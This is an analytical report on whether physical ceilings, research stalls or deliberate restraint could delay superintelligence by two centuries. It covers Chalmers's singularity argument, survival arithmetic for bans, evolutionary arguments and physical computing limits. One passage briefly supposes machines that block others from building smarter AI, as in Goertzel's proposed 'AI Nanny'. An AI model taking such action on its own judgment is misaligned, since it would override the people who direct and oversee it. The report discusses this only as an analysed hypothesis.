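# Could limits on intelligence or deliberate restraint delay superintelligence for centuries?

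## What the question asks, and how long a delay would have to hold

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of experts, across nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers on the subject mostly argue about how soon it might arrive and how dangerous it would be. It might also not arrive for a very long time, either because something caps or stalls the growth of machine ability, or because people could build it and choose not to. "Centuries" means at least two hundred years, so a delay that begins in 2026 would have to last until at least 2226. For comparison, AI research is seventy years old, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956.

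### What counts as superintelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave an early definition of superintelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that would be far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. That work includes designing machines, he reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and researchers now call the loop behind it recursive self-improvement.

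Good compared his machine with individual people. In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", but he didn't specify which humans, or how many of them working together. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey of expert opinion, uses the same definition.

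*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group led from Google DeepMind, starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, which it defines as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by its definition, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do the work perhaps ten times faster. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because experts with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem, and no machine would ever count as better than people.

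A long delay is more likely under a stricter definition of superintelligence. Suppose machines improve until they comfortably outdo every individual in every field, but stop before they can match what a research community of thirty thousand can do in a decade. They would meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine but not the stricter definition used by Genewein and colleagues. Someone who expects no superintelligence for centuries might mean only that machines won't meet the stricter definition, which could be true even if machines had changed the world almost beyond recognition.

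AI in late 2026 is hard to place on this scale because its abilities are so uneven. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. Their examples of superhuman feats include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days. Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, though a newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim. A week earlier, in *AI #195*, Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

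### Ceiling, stall and restraint

Three different things could keep superintelligence away for two hundred years. A *ceiling* is a level of ability that no machine, or no machine of a given kind, can pass. A *stall* is a long halt or near-halt in progress below any ceiling, for want of ideas, data, energy, money or experiments. *Restraint* is a decision by people or states not to build superintelligence although they could, or could learn to. (Restraint is one example of what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a defeater, meaning anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build more intelligent ones.)

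A true ceiling on intelligence never ends. A stall ends when someone finds the missing idea or pays for the missing power stations, and restraint ends when enough people change their minds or one party decides to go ahead regardless. A ceiling and a stall look the same to laboratories, which spend more and gain little in both cases. Even a long run of failure can't rule out a later breakthrough, which would show that the trouble had been a stall, so the case for a ceiling has to rest on theory.

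Restraint can take the form of a pause, which ends at a set date or when some condition is met, or a prohibition, which stands until someone repeals it. Companies have so far tried only short delays. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report by Ars Technica that Anthropic has put off training its next model and imposed a fourteen-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. A two-hundred-year delay would be more than five thousand times as long as that waiting period.

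Catastrophe is a fourth route, but the dispute is about the other three. A war or pandemic that destroyed the chip industry, or killed the people who run it, would greatly delay superintelligence. But its likelihood depends on how fragile civilisation is, and has little to do with the limits of machines or deliberate choices about them. Surveys tend to exclude catastrophe for the same reason. Müller and Bostrom, for example, told their respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption".

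### Where progress could level off

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has drawn up the most useful list of possible ceilings on intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he models how AI systems might speed up their own improvement and identifies six places where that improvement could level off.

The highest limit is on intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could still lose a game stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. The next limits are on intelligence per unit of resource. Even with perfect algorithms and hardware, a mind needs energy and matter, and the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. A mind that drew on the whole galaxy might be smarter than one that drew on a single star, but the wait for it would be very long. That wait doesn't matter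 for this question, because a human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so a mind limited to the output of one star would still have a lot of room to surpass us.

Ord's next two candidate limits are the hardware paradigm and the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same amount of computation. These limits apply to particular kinds of machine, and people can escape them by building a different kind. So proof of a hard limit on neural networks would not by itself imply a delay of centuries. To predict a delay that long, one would also have to predict a stall in which nobody finds a replacement for two hundred years.

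The remaining two limits are lower still. Existing training data, together with whatever AI systems could gather while they improve themselves, may lack a lot of information, especially about context and about things that people know but never put into words. A system could be very intelligent and still lack certain skills as a result. Self-improvement may also stop even earlier because of some limitation in the AI that began it. Either limit could stop progress for a while, but people can collect more data or start again from a different system, and two hundred years is a long time in which to do so.

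Ord complains that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume that improvement would stop only at the limits of intelligence. He is right that it could stop well below those limits, but an AI at that level could still be superintelligent. To delay superintelligence, improvement would have to stop before reaching it.

### How low a ceiling would have to be

Genewein and colleagues accept a long list of limits on any machine, from the speed of light to problems that no computer can solve. They still think it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near the human level, at least once one counts large collectives of AI systems. These views are compatible because the limits may lie well above human ability. The distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible is the *headroom*. If it is large, machines could reach their limits, never improve further, and still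 be superintelligent.

So a ceiling on intelligence prevents superintelligence only if it falls within a fairly narrow range. It must be below whatever threshold one has chosen for superintelligence, but it can't be below what machines can already do. Each time a machine does something new, the bottom of the range rises in that field.

The ceiling might also fail if it limited only the quality of a machine's thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster; a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together; and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Suppose a ceiling held quality at the level of a good human expert but did not limit speed or the number of copies. Thirty thousand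 experts working for ten years supply 300,000 expert-years of thought. Thirty thousand copies of the machine, each running ten times as fast as a person, would supply the same amount in one year. The copies would have to outdo the human team to meet the bar that Genewein and colleagues set, but more copies, or a quicker way of sharing what each one learns, might be enough.

More copies and faster processing do not help with every task. Some problems cannot be divided into parts, and an experiment on a living organism cannot run faster than the organism's biology allows. Read strictly, the requirement of tenfold speed would disqualify any machine from such tasks. But a few such tasks would not rule out superintelligence, because the definitions cover only *nearly* all tasks. A ceiling on intelligence would support the case for a delay of centuries only if it were close to the human level,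 applied to a large share of intellectual work, and could not be overcome by more speed or more copies.

### The arithmetic of duration

Unlike a ceiling, stalls and restraint can fail. The chance that this happens in any one year is the *annual failure rate*, and a simple starting assumption is that it is the same every year. If the rate is *h*, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, because the barrier has to hold in every one of those years. Given a desired chance of lasting *n* years, this formula can be solved for the highest annual failure rate that would achieve it.

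| Length of delay | Highest annual failure rate for an even chance | Highest annual failure rate for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.4% | 0.53% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 0.21% |
| 100 years | 0.69% | 0.11% |
| 200 years | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| 500 years | 0.14% | 0.02% |

An even chance of a delay lasting two hundred years therefore requires an annual failure rate of about 0.35%, or one in 290. A 90% chance requires about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. Intuition is a poor guide to small annual risks. For example, a treaty with a 98% chance of surviving each year has less than a 2% chance of surviving two hundred years.

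If a barrier to superintelligence has a constant chance of failing each year, its survival follows the same mathematics as radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies this mathematics to the way AI systems fail at longer tasks, and his formulas carry over directly. A barrier is 90% likely to last only about a seventh of its half-life, so one with a 90% chance of lasting two centuries must have an even chance of lasting some 1,300 years. On this model, a prohibition that has held for a hundred years is no more likely to survive the next year than one that came into force yesterday.

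Real barriers may well grow stronger or weaker with age, and over two centuries that matters at least as much as how strong they are at the start. *Survival Strategies* (2008) explains that under any constant risk, however small, the chance of lasting *n* years falls towards zero as *n* grows, so anything that is to last indefinitely needs a yearly risk that keeps falling. Suppose a prohibition has a 1% risk of collapse in its first year, and that risk shrinks by a hundredth of itself every year as people get used to obeying. The prohibition has about a 37% chance of lasting forever. If the risk instead starts at 0.35% but doubles every twenty years, perhaps because the forbidden thing keeps getting cheaper to make, the chance that the prohibition survives falls to 50% after about sixty years. With a constant 0.35% risk, that would take about two hundred years.

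If a true ceiling on intelligence exists and lies low enough, its failure rate is zero and it would hold indefinitely. The only uncertainty is whether there is such a ceiling. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a ceiling near the human level, and thinks that otherwise whatever stands in the way has a failure rate of 2% a year. The chance of a two-century delay is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 12%, nearly all of it from the ceiling. Averaging the two cases into a single failure rate of 1.8% a year would wrongly give a chance of under 3%. Ord notes the general rule that a mixture of different constant rates decays more slowly than a single constant rate does.

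A forecast for a single date can hide this difference. Someone who gives a 12% chance to no superintelligence before 2226 might hold the view just described, with its possible ceiling, or might think that any delay has a constant chance of a little over 1% a year of ending. Both views give the same probability for 2226, but the chance of no superintelligence before 2426 is still 10% on the first view and little more than 1% on the second.

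The views would also lead to different conclusions as time passed. On the first view, a century without superintelligence should raise the probability of a ceiling from 10% to about 46%, because a barrier with a 2% chance of failing each year would probably have failed by then. This holds only if people spent the century trying to build superintelligence, since its absence under a prohibition that everyone obeyed would be no evidence of a ceiling.

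## The case that superintelligence arrives within centuries unless something stops it

The probability we should give to a ceiling or a lasting stall depends on how strong the reasons are to expect superintelligence without one. Chalmers (2010) stated those reasons most carefully in *The Singularity*. He turned Good's remark about machines that design better machines into an argument with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

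### The premises and their timetable

The argument runs as follows.

1. There will be human-level AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence, soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that superintelligence will arrive before too long unless something prevents it. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the smartest human as that person is beyond a mouse.

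He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The whole sequence therefore takes centuries, and he allows an extra century or so of slack. He chose these periods to be conservative. In 2010 he guessed that human-level AI had a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. Others had predicted earlier dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, predicted a singularity by 2021. Those failed predictions are a reason to distrust confident dates a few decades away, but they are only weak evidence against a forecast of centuries.

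Chalmers deliberately counts as defeaters only things that keep people or machines from using an ability they already have. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted, the conclusion would be trivial, because it would mean only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. A ceiling on intelligence that made superintelligence impossible to build would therefore make one of the premises false rather than count as a defeater.

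### Copying the brain

The main argument that human-level AI will arrive starts from brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. An emulation that behaves as a human does would be a human-level AI, so human-level AI will arrive unless something prevents it.

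Some well-known objections to AI do not defeat this argument. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block held that a system could duplicate human behaviour without having a mind, but superintelligence here is defined by what a system can do. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that if brains can use such processes, an artificial device might use them too. He takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical, which no device could copy, affects how the brain behaves. He has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence for this stronger claim.

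The literary theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised the more practical worry that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers (2012) replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* with what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for any remaining internal structure and large-scale architecture, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

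That schedule ends around 2300, not counting the decades he allows for the later steps. Someone could therefore accept every premise, suppose that no defeater appears, and still expect no superintelligence before 2226. Ruling out a two-century delay requires a tighter timetable than the argument supplies, and the evidence for it has to come from the progress of AI.

### What evolution proves

Chalmers also argues that since natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

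Shulman and Bostrom (2012) object in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that our own evolution doesn't by itself show whether intelligence is easy to evolve. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to look back on their planet's history would find that it had evolved there, because the other planets would have nobody to notice the failure.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Some people accept the self-indication assumption, which holds that one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as if it doesn't, so on this view one should believe that it evolves easily despite almost any contrary evidence. But the same assumption also implies that one should be certain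 the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as one gave that idea any chance to begin with. Anyone who finds this hard to accept will want evidence about evolution itself.

The rival school accepts the self-sampling assumption, which treats each of us as a random draw from all observers. On this view, the useful evidence is whatever our existence did not guarantee, such as the intelligence of octopuses. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. Humans would still exist if none of these animals had become intelligent, so the path from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably does not require extraordinary luck.

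The timing of evolution on Earth is also evidence. Suppose evolution had to pass through several very improbable steps in order. On the rare planets where it succeeded in time, the steps would be spaced at roughly similar intervals, and about the same amount of time would remain between the last step and the end of the planet's habitable life. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion years of habitability left, so its history has room for only a handful of such steps. Shulman and Bostrom put the number below eight, with at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

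But one such step is enough to break the argument. It could lie in the origin of nervous systems, which evolved only once, or between the cleverest animals and us. This objection weakens the evolution argument, but the argument still rules out many, though not all, of the ways intelligence could be hard to produce.

The evolutionary argument also does little to fix a date. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year, with about 10²⁵ neurons, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, they would reach the low end of the range in a century and the high end in nearly 190 years. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for deciding whether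 this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

Engineers might find a shortcut instead of copying evolution, just as aircraft designers achieved flight without repeating the evolution of birds. But to infer that engineers will produce intelligence because evolution did, one has to assume that they are good at finding shortcuts, and Shulman and Bostrom note that support for this assumption has to come from somewhere other than evolution. With enough confidence in engineers, one wouldn't need the example of evolution. Chalmers accepted that these doubts had some force, and in his reply he relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolution argument a secondary role.

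### Does "extendible" assume the answer?

The argument that human-level AI will lead to AI cleverer than any person depends on whether the first human-level AI comes from an extendible method, which Chalmers defines as one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". If it does, people will by definition soon be able to build a more intelligent system.

Someone who suspects a ceiling near the human level can fairly object that the definition of "extendible" assumes the conclusion. A method of building AI might improve steadily until it matched people and then stop. It would look extendible the whole time it was improving, and nobody could show that a method was extendible in the required sense until it had passed the human level.

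The premise has independent support, so the argument is not circular. Programmers have been able to improve almost every program they have written, and they can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. This ordinary inference from past to future software has some force, but it is least convincing to someone who thinks the human level is special, and the definition does not strengthen it. Evidence of machines that already outperform people at particular tasks would help more.

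The best argument for human-level AI, brain emulation, also doesn't lead directly to greater-than-human AI. Emulation is not an extendible method, because making an already accurate copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it any cleverer. Chalmers recognizes this and replies that emulated brains running on fast hardware, or in large groups, would help people find a method that does extend. This is plausible, but the step to greater-than-human AI then depends on a further discovery.

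The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small, finite extension at this stage, since cleverer systems would later devise new methods. He is right that a finite extension is enough, but "small" understates the gap between his human-level AI, which need only match an average person, and its successor, which has to beat the best.

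### From clever machines to superintelligence

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. The first step is fairly secure, because people built the machine, so a machine that designs better than people can design something better than itself. But this reasoning doesn't establish how large each improvement will be, and a series of improvements can continue forever and still add up to only a small gain.

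Chalmers therefore adds what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process, assuming one can measure intelligence in this way. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above their starting point.

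Even under the proportionality thesis, the date depends on how long each generation takes. If each took four years, 49 generations would take 196 years. Chalmers expects the machines' faster hardware to make later generations much shorter. That is reasonable for thinking, but less obviously so for running experiments or building chip factories.

Diminishing returns could also delay superintelligence by more than a century without putting a ceiling on ability. In the simplest model Ord considers, ability grows at a rate proportional to some power of its current level. Suppose it begins by growing at 10% a year and has to increase a hundredfold. If the power is one, growth is exponential and the increase takes about 46 years. If the power is one half, it takes 180 years. Thorstad (2024) also challenges these growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, while granting for the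 sake of argument that AI may approach the human level.

To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a modest difference in their ability to design things led to a huge difference in results, with Turing producing the computer and the average person nothing important. The comparison is weak support because Turing could draw on generations of earlier mathematics, and we can't tell from one exceptional man how the returns change as designers become more intelligent than any human.

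A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks illustrated the weakness with a parody. If people trained a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, it could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. The comparison is not exact, because designers of machines can replace the brain with something else. Still, Chalmers regretted that none of the 26 responses to his paper dealt with the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

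His fallback is that speed and numbers could make up for a lack of quality. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Such a being would be very close to a superintelligence, even if its thoughts were no deeper than theirs.

### Where an opponent has to disagree

Chalmers groups the possible obstacles by which part of the argument they break. Human intelligence might already be near the upper limit of what is possible. Higher levels might exist, but people might not be clever enough to build machines that reach them, which he calls a failure of takeoff. Gains in intelligence might bring diminishing returns, which he considers perhaps the most serious of these structural obstacles. Machines might also keep improving at one thing, such as programming, without improving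 much at science or politics. The last group, which he calls defeaters, includes unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages, and obstacles of motivation. People might not want to build the machines, or might stop others from building them.

Each reason for expecting a delay of centuries has a place in this scheme.

| Reason for expecting a long delay | What it does to the argument |
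|---|---|
| Physics sets a low ceiling | Contradicts the step from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence |
| Some problems defeat any computer | Contradicts the same step, if enough intellectual work depends on those problems |
| Intelligence cannot rise far above the human kind | Contradicts the step beyond the human level, or the proportionality thesis |
| Progress stalls | Contradicts "before long" or "soon after", or supplies a defeater of circumstance |
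| People choose not to build it | Contradicts no premise, but supplies a defeater of motivation |

A stall fits two descriptions because the line between them is blurred. If the world runs short of energy for its computers, we can say that people have the ability to build superintelligence but can't use it, or that they never had the ability. Chalmers admits this but doesn't think it matters, since the machines don't get built either way.

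Chalmers thinks superintelligence is most likely to be stopped by a choice not to build it or to prevent others from building it, though he doubts that prevention could work indefinitely, partly because rival states would want the machines. Machines smarter than humans might also decline to build successors, or stop anyone else from doing so. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building such a machine, an "AI Nanny", to block further progress until people understood the risks. Chalmers objects that this extra duty would make the nanny harder to build than an ordinary machine of equal ability, so someone would probably have built something more capable by the time it was ready. Only an enormous coordinated project might avoid this problem, and one breakaway group could ruin it.

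If Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is true, every such barrier is temporary. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, it holds that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". The conjecture is consistent with a ceiling set by physics, but it rules out a permanent stall below that ceiling unless people stop those efforts.

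The condition is harder to apply to restraint. If it fails only when all science stops, then the conjecture implies that a ban on superintelligence will eventually collapse as long as other research continues. If it fails whenever people stop work on superintelligence itself, then a ban that everyone obeyed could last forever without contradicting the conjecture. The first reading, which is stronger, needs evidence about how bans break down, and the conjecture provides none. The conjecture also gives no date, so even a ban that was certain to collapse might last two hundred years first.

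## The case that physics sets a ceiling

Every computer needs energy, gives off heat, takes up space and can't send signals faster than light. Physicists have turned these facts into numerical limits that hold for computers of any design. If those limits lay close to what the human brain already does, Chalmers's argument would fail at its last step. A more modest version of the case concerns only silicon chips, which will probably stop improving long before the laws of physics require it.

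### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Some heat is unavoidable because erasing a memory cell leaves it in the same state whether it held a 0 or a 1, but the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. The difference must therefore pass into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

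This limit applies to erasing information, which computing doesn't always require. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly speculated that every logical operation must give off *kT* ln 2 of heat. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so one can always recover the input from the output, and no minimum applies. The operation AND returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so AND erases information and must give off heat.

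In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only steps it can run backwards. Engineers have built circuits on this principle that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones. But real machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing it, so the heat never falls to zero.

The formula suggests that a colder computer would use less energy. On Earth this would save nothing overall, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved. Running cold would help a machine in deep space, where the surroundings are already cold.

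### Speed and memory

Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* of time to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it (ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). Each logical operation requires such a move, so a computer can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second. Lloyd applied this limit to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumed it could use all the energy in its mass, *E* = *mc*², and found a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

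Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. His figure is *c*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, which is a quarter of Lloyd's. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the energy-time uncertainty relation, so the later derivation is safer to rely on.

A bound derived by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein limits memory. A sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound. Lloyd's estimate for his laptop is far lower, at about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

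Nobody is likely to build the ultimate laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. To remove its errors, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

He also considers a computer of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, well over a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So heat would stop a realistic machine long before the limits on speed did, unless nearly all its steps were reversible.

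Even these enormous numbers can be too small for a machine that searches blindly. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) applied the physical limits to machines that learn by trying out candidate programs. He started from Lloyd's earlier estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. That is about 2³⁹⁹, so without prior knowledge, even a computer the size of the universe could not have been sure of finding a rule that takes more than about 400 bits (about fifty characters of text) to write down.

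Much human knowledge is longer than that. People still acquired it by building each discovery on earlier ones, and Özkural concludes that machines will have to learn the same way. His limit applies to blind search by humans and machines alike, so it gives no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level.

### The speed of light

The speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, limits how large a mind can be if its parts have to work together quickly. In Lloyd's laptop, each bit could change about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other. Such a machine would behave more like a vast crowd than a single mind, because each part would do a lot of work between messages. A defender of a ceiling can therefore argue that a mind cannot be large, fast and closely integrated at once.

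The speed of light limits how large a system can be if its parts must communicate quickly, but the brain is nowhere near that limit. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a 10-centimetre brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a small country could therefore exchange messages between its furthest parts about as quickly as a brain can.

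A faster machine would have to be smaller to stay equally well integrated. It could be 300 metres across if it ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, and 30 centimetres across, still wider than a human head, if it ran a million times as fast. Signals in real cables travel somewhat more slowly than light, and switches add further delays, but these corrections are small given that light travels three million times as fast as nerve signals.

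### How close the brain comes to the limits

The brain uses about 20 watts. Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at body temperature is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. By comparison, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP a second.

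The figure of 7 × 10²¹ counts bit erasures and 10¹⁵ counts FLOPs, so their ratio of seven million doesn't measure how far the brain falls short of the physical limit. Multiplying two numbers on an ordinary chip involves many logic gates, most of which lose information, so one FLOP requires many bit erasures. The brain doesn't do arithmetic on binary numbers at all. Carlsmith's figures describe what a computer would need to do the brain's work, and Landauer's minimum applies to the erasure of a single bit in any device.

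A rough comparison can assume a generous 10,000 bit erasures for each FLOP. A computer that matched the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would then erase 10¹⁹ bits a second, and at Landauer's minimum it would need only 0.03 watts. The brain's 20 watts could power about 700 such computers. If matching the brain instead took 10²¹ FLOP a second, the computer would need at least 30 kilowatts, about 1,500 times as much as the brain. Someone who believes the higher estimate can reasonably say that the brain is remarkably efficient and that conventional arithmetic might never match it watt for watt.

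But a machine doesn't have to be as energy-efficient as the brain. A data centre can easily supply thirty kilowatts, and a site that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. A low limit on efficiency would make superintelligence expensive to run, but it would set a ceiling on intelligence only if nobody could afford the power.

The brain's energy use per signal also suggests that it has room to improve. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells communicate, and together they carry perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by that rate gives an energy use per signal of between seven million and 700 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. A synapse may well do more than one bit's worth of work each time, and sending a reliable signal over any distance takes more energy than Landauer's minimum.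 But the brain would be at the limit only if each signal did work that no device could do with fewer than several million erasures.

### When silicon runs out

The case is stronger when it concerns the chips people can manufacture. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how efficient chips built with CMOS, the standard silicon design, could become. They added up the energy that chips lose when transistors switch, when signals charge the wires and when current leaks. Their central estimate was that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of the time. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys has grown by half each year for six decades. If energy efficiency grew at the same rate, silicon would reach its limit in about 13 years, before 2040.

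Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let neural networks run on less memory, thinks the useful improvements have already ended. He published an essay titled *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. He later said that an AI model had written more than 95% of the text from his dictation, so the exact wording deserves less weight than the argument. His definition of AGI is stricter than this report's because it also requires the ability to do physical work.

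Dettmers starts from the fact that a computer has to move information as well as transform it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they help much less with fetching data from memory, which gets steeply harder with distance. The effect is already visible in a chip's caches, the small stores of data kept close to the processor. Larger caches use the same technology as smaller ones but respond more slowly because their contents are further away. Designers now give most of a chip's area to memory. Dettmers argues that they could easily fit in far more arithmetic units, but those units would sit idle waiting for data.

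He claims that the performance of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, peaked relative to cost around 2018. Since then manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once. They added faster memory and special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. They also cut the number of bits used to represent each number from 16 to 8 and then to 4, which leaves little to cut. Gains from better arrangements of chips within a data centre will run out in 2026 or 2027.

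Dettmers also believes that linear progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to provide that growth, but now it has to come from spending more money. He concluded that scaling had perhaps one or two years left, and that a superintelligence couldn't extend it because the chips and the transformer (the neural network design behind current language models) are already close to the physical optimum.

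The point about numerical precision is hard to dispute, because nobody can represent a number with less than one bit. The wider claim about one-off improvements is weaker. Engineers can introduce each invention only once, but a long run of them can still look like a steady trend, as it did for much of the six decades that Genewein and colleagues describe. To show that the run has ended, Dettmers would have to rule out inventions nobody has made yet. His claim about the transformer has a similar gap, because a design might be nearly optimal at moving data around a chip and still learn much less from each example than another design would.

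Even if chips never improved again, existing ones could supply a great deal of computation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts. That matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, at 35 times the brain's power. A gigawatt site could run about a million of these chips after allowing for cooling. That is enough raw arithmetic for a million brains if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, or for one brain at his upper figure of 10²¹. A halt in chip progress would be a serious obstacle only if the brain's work needed something near the upper figure, and perhaps not even then, since people can build more than one site.

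Memory is a tighter constraint, as Dettmers's argument implies. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take between 1,250 and 12,500 of them, drawing roughly one to nine megawatts. Moving data among thousands of chips is slow and difficult, but they would still draw at most about a hundredth of the power of a gigawatt site.

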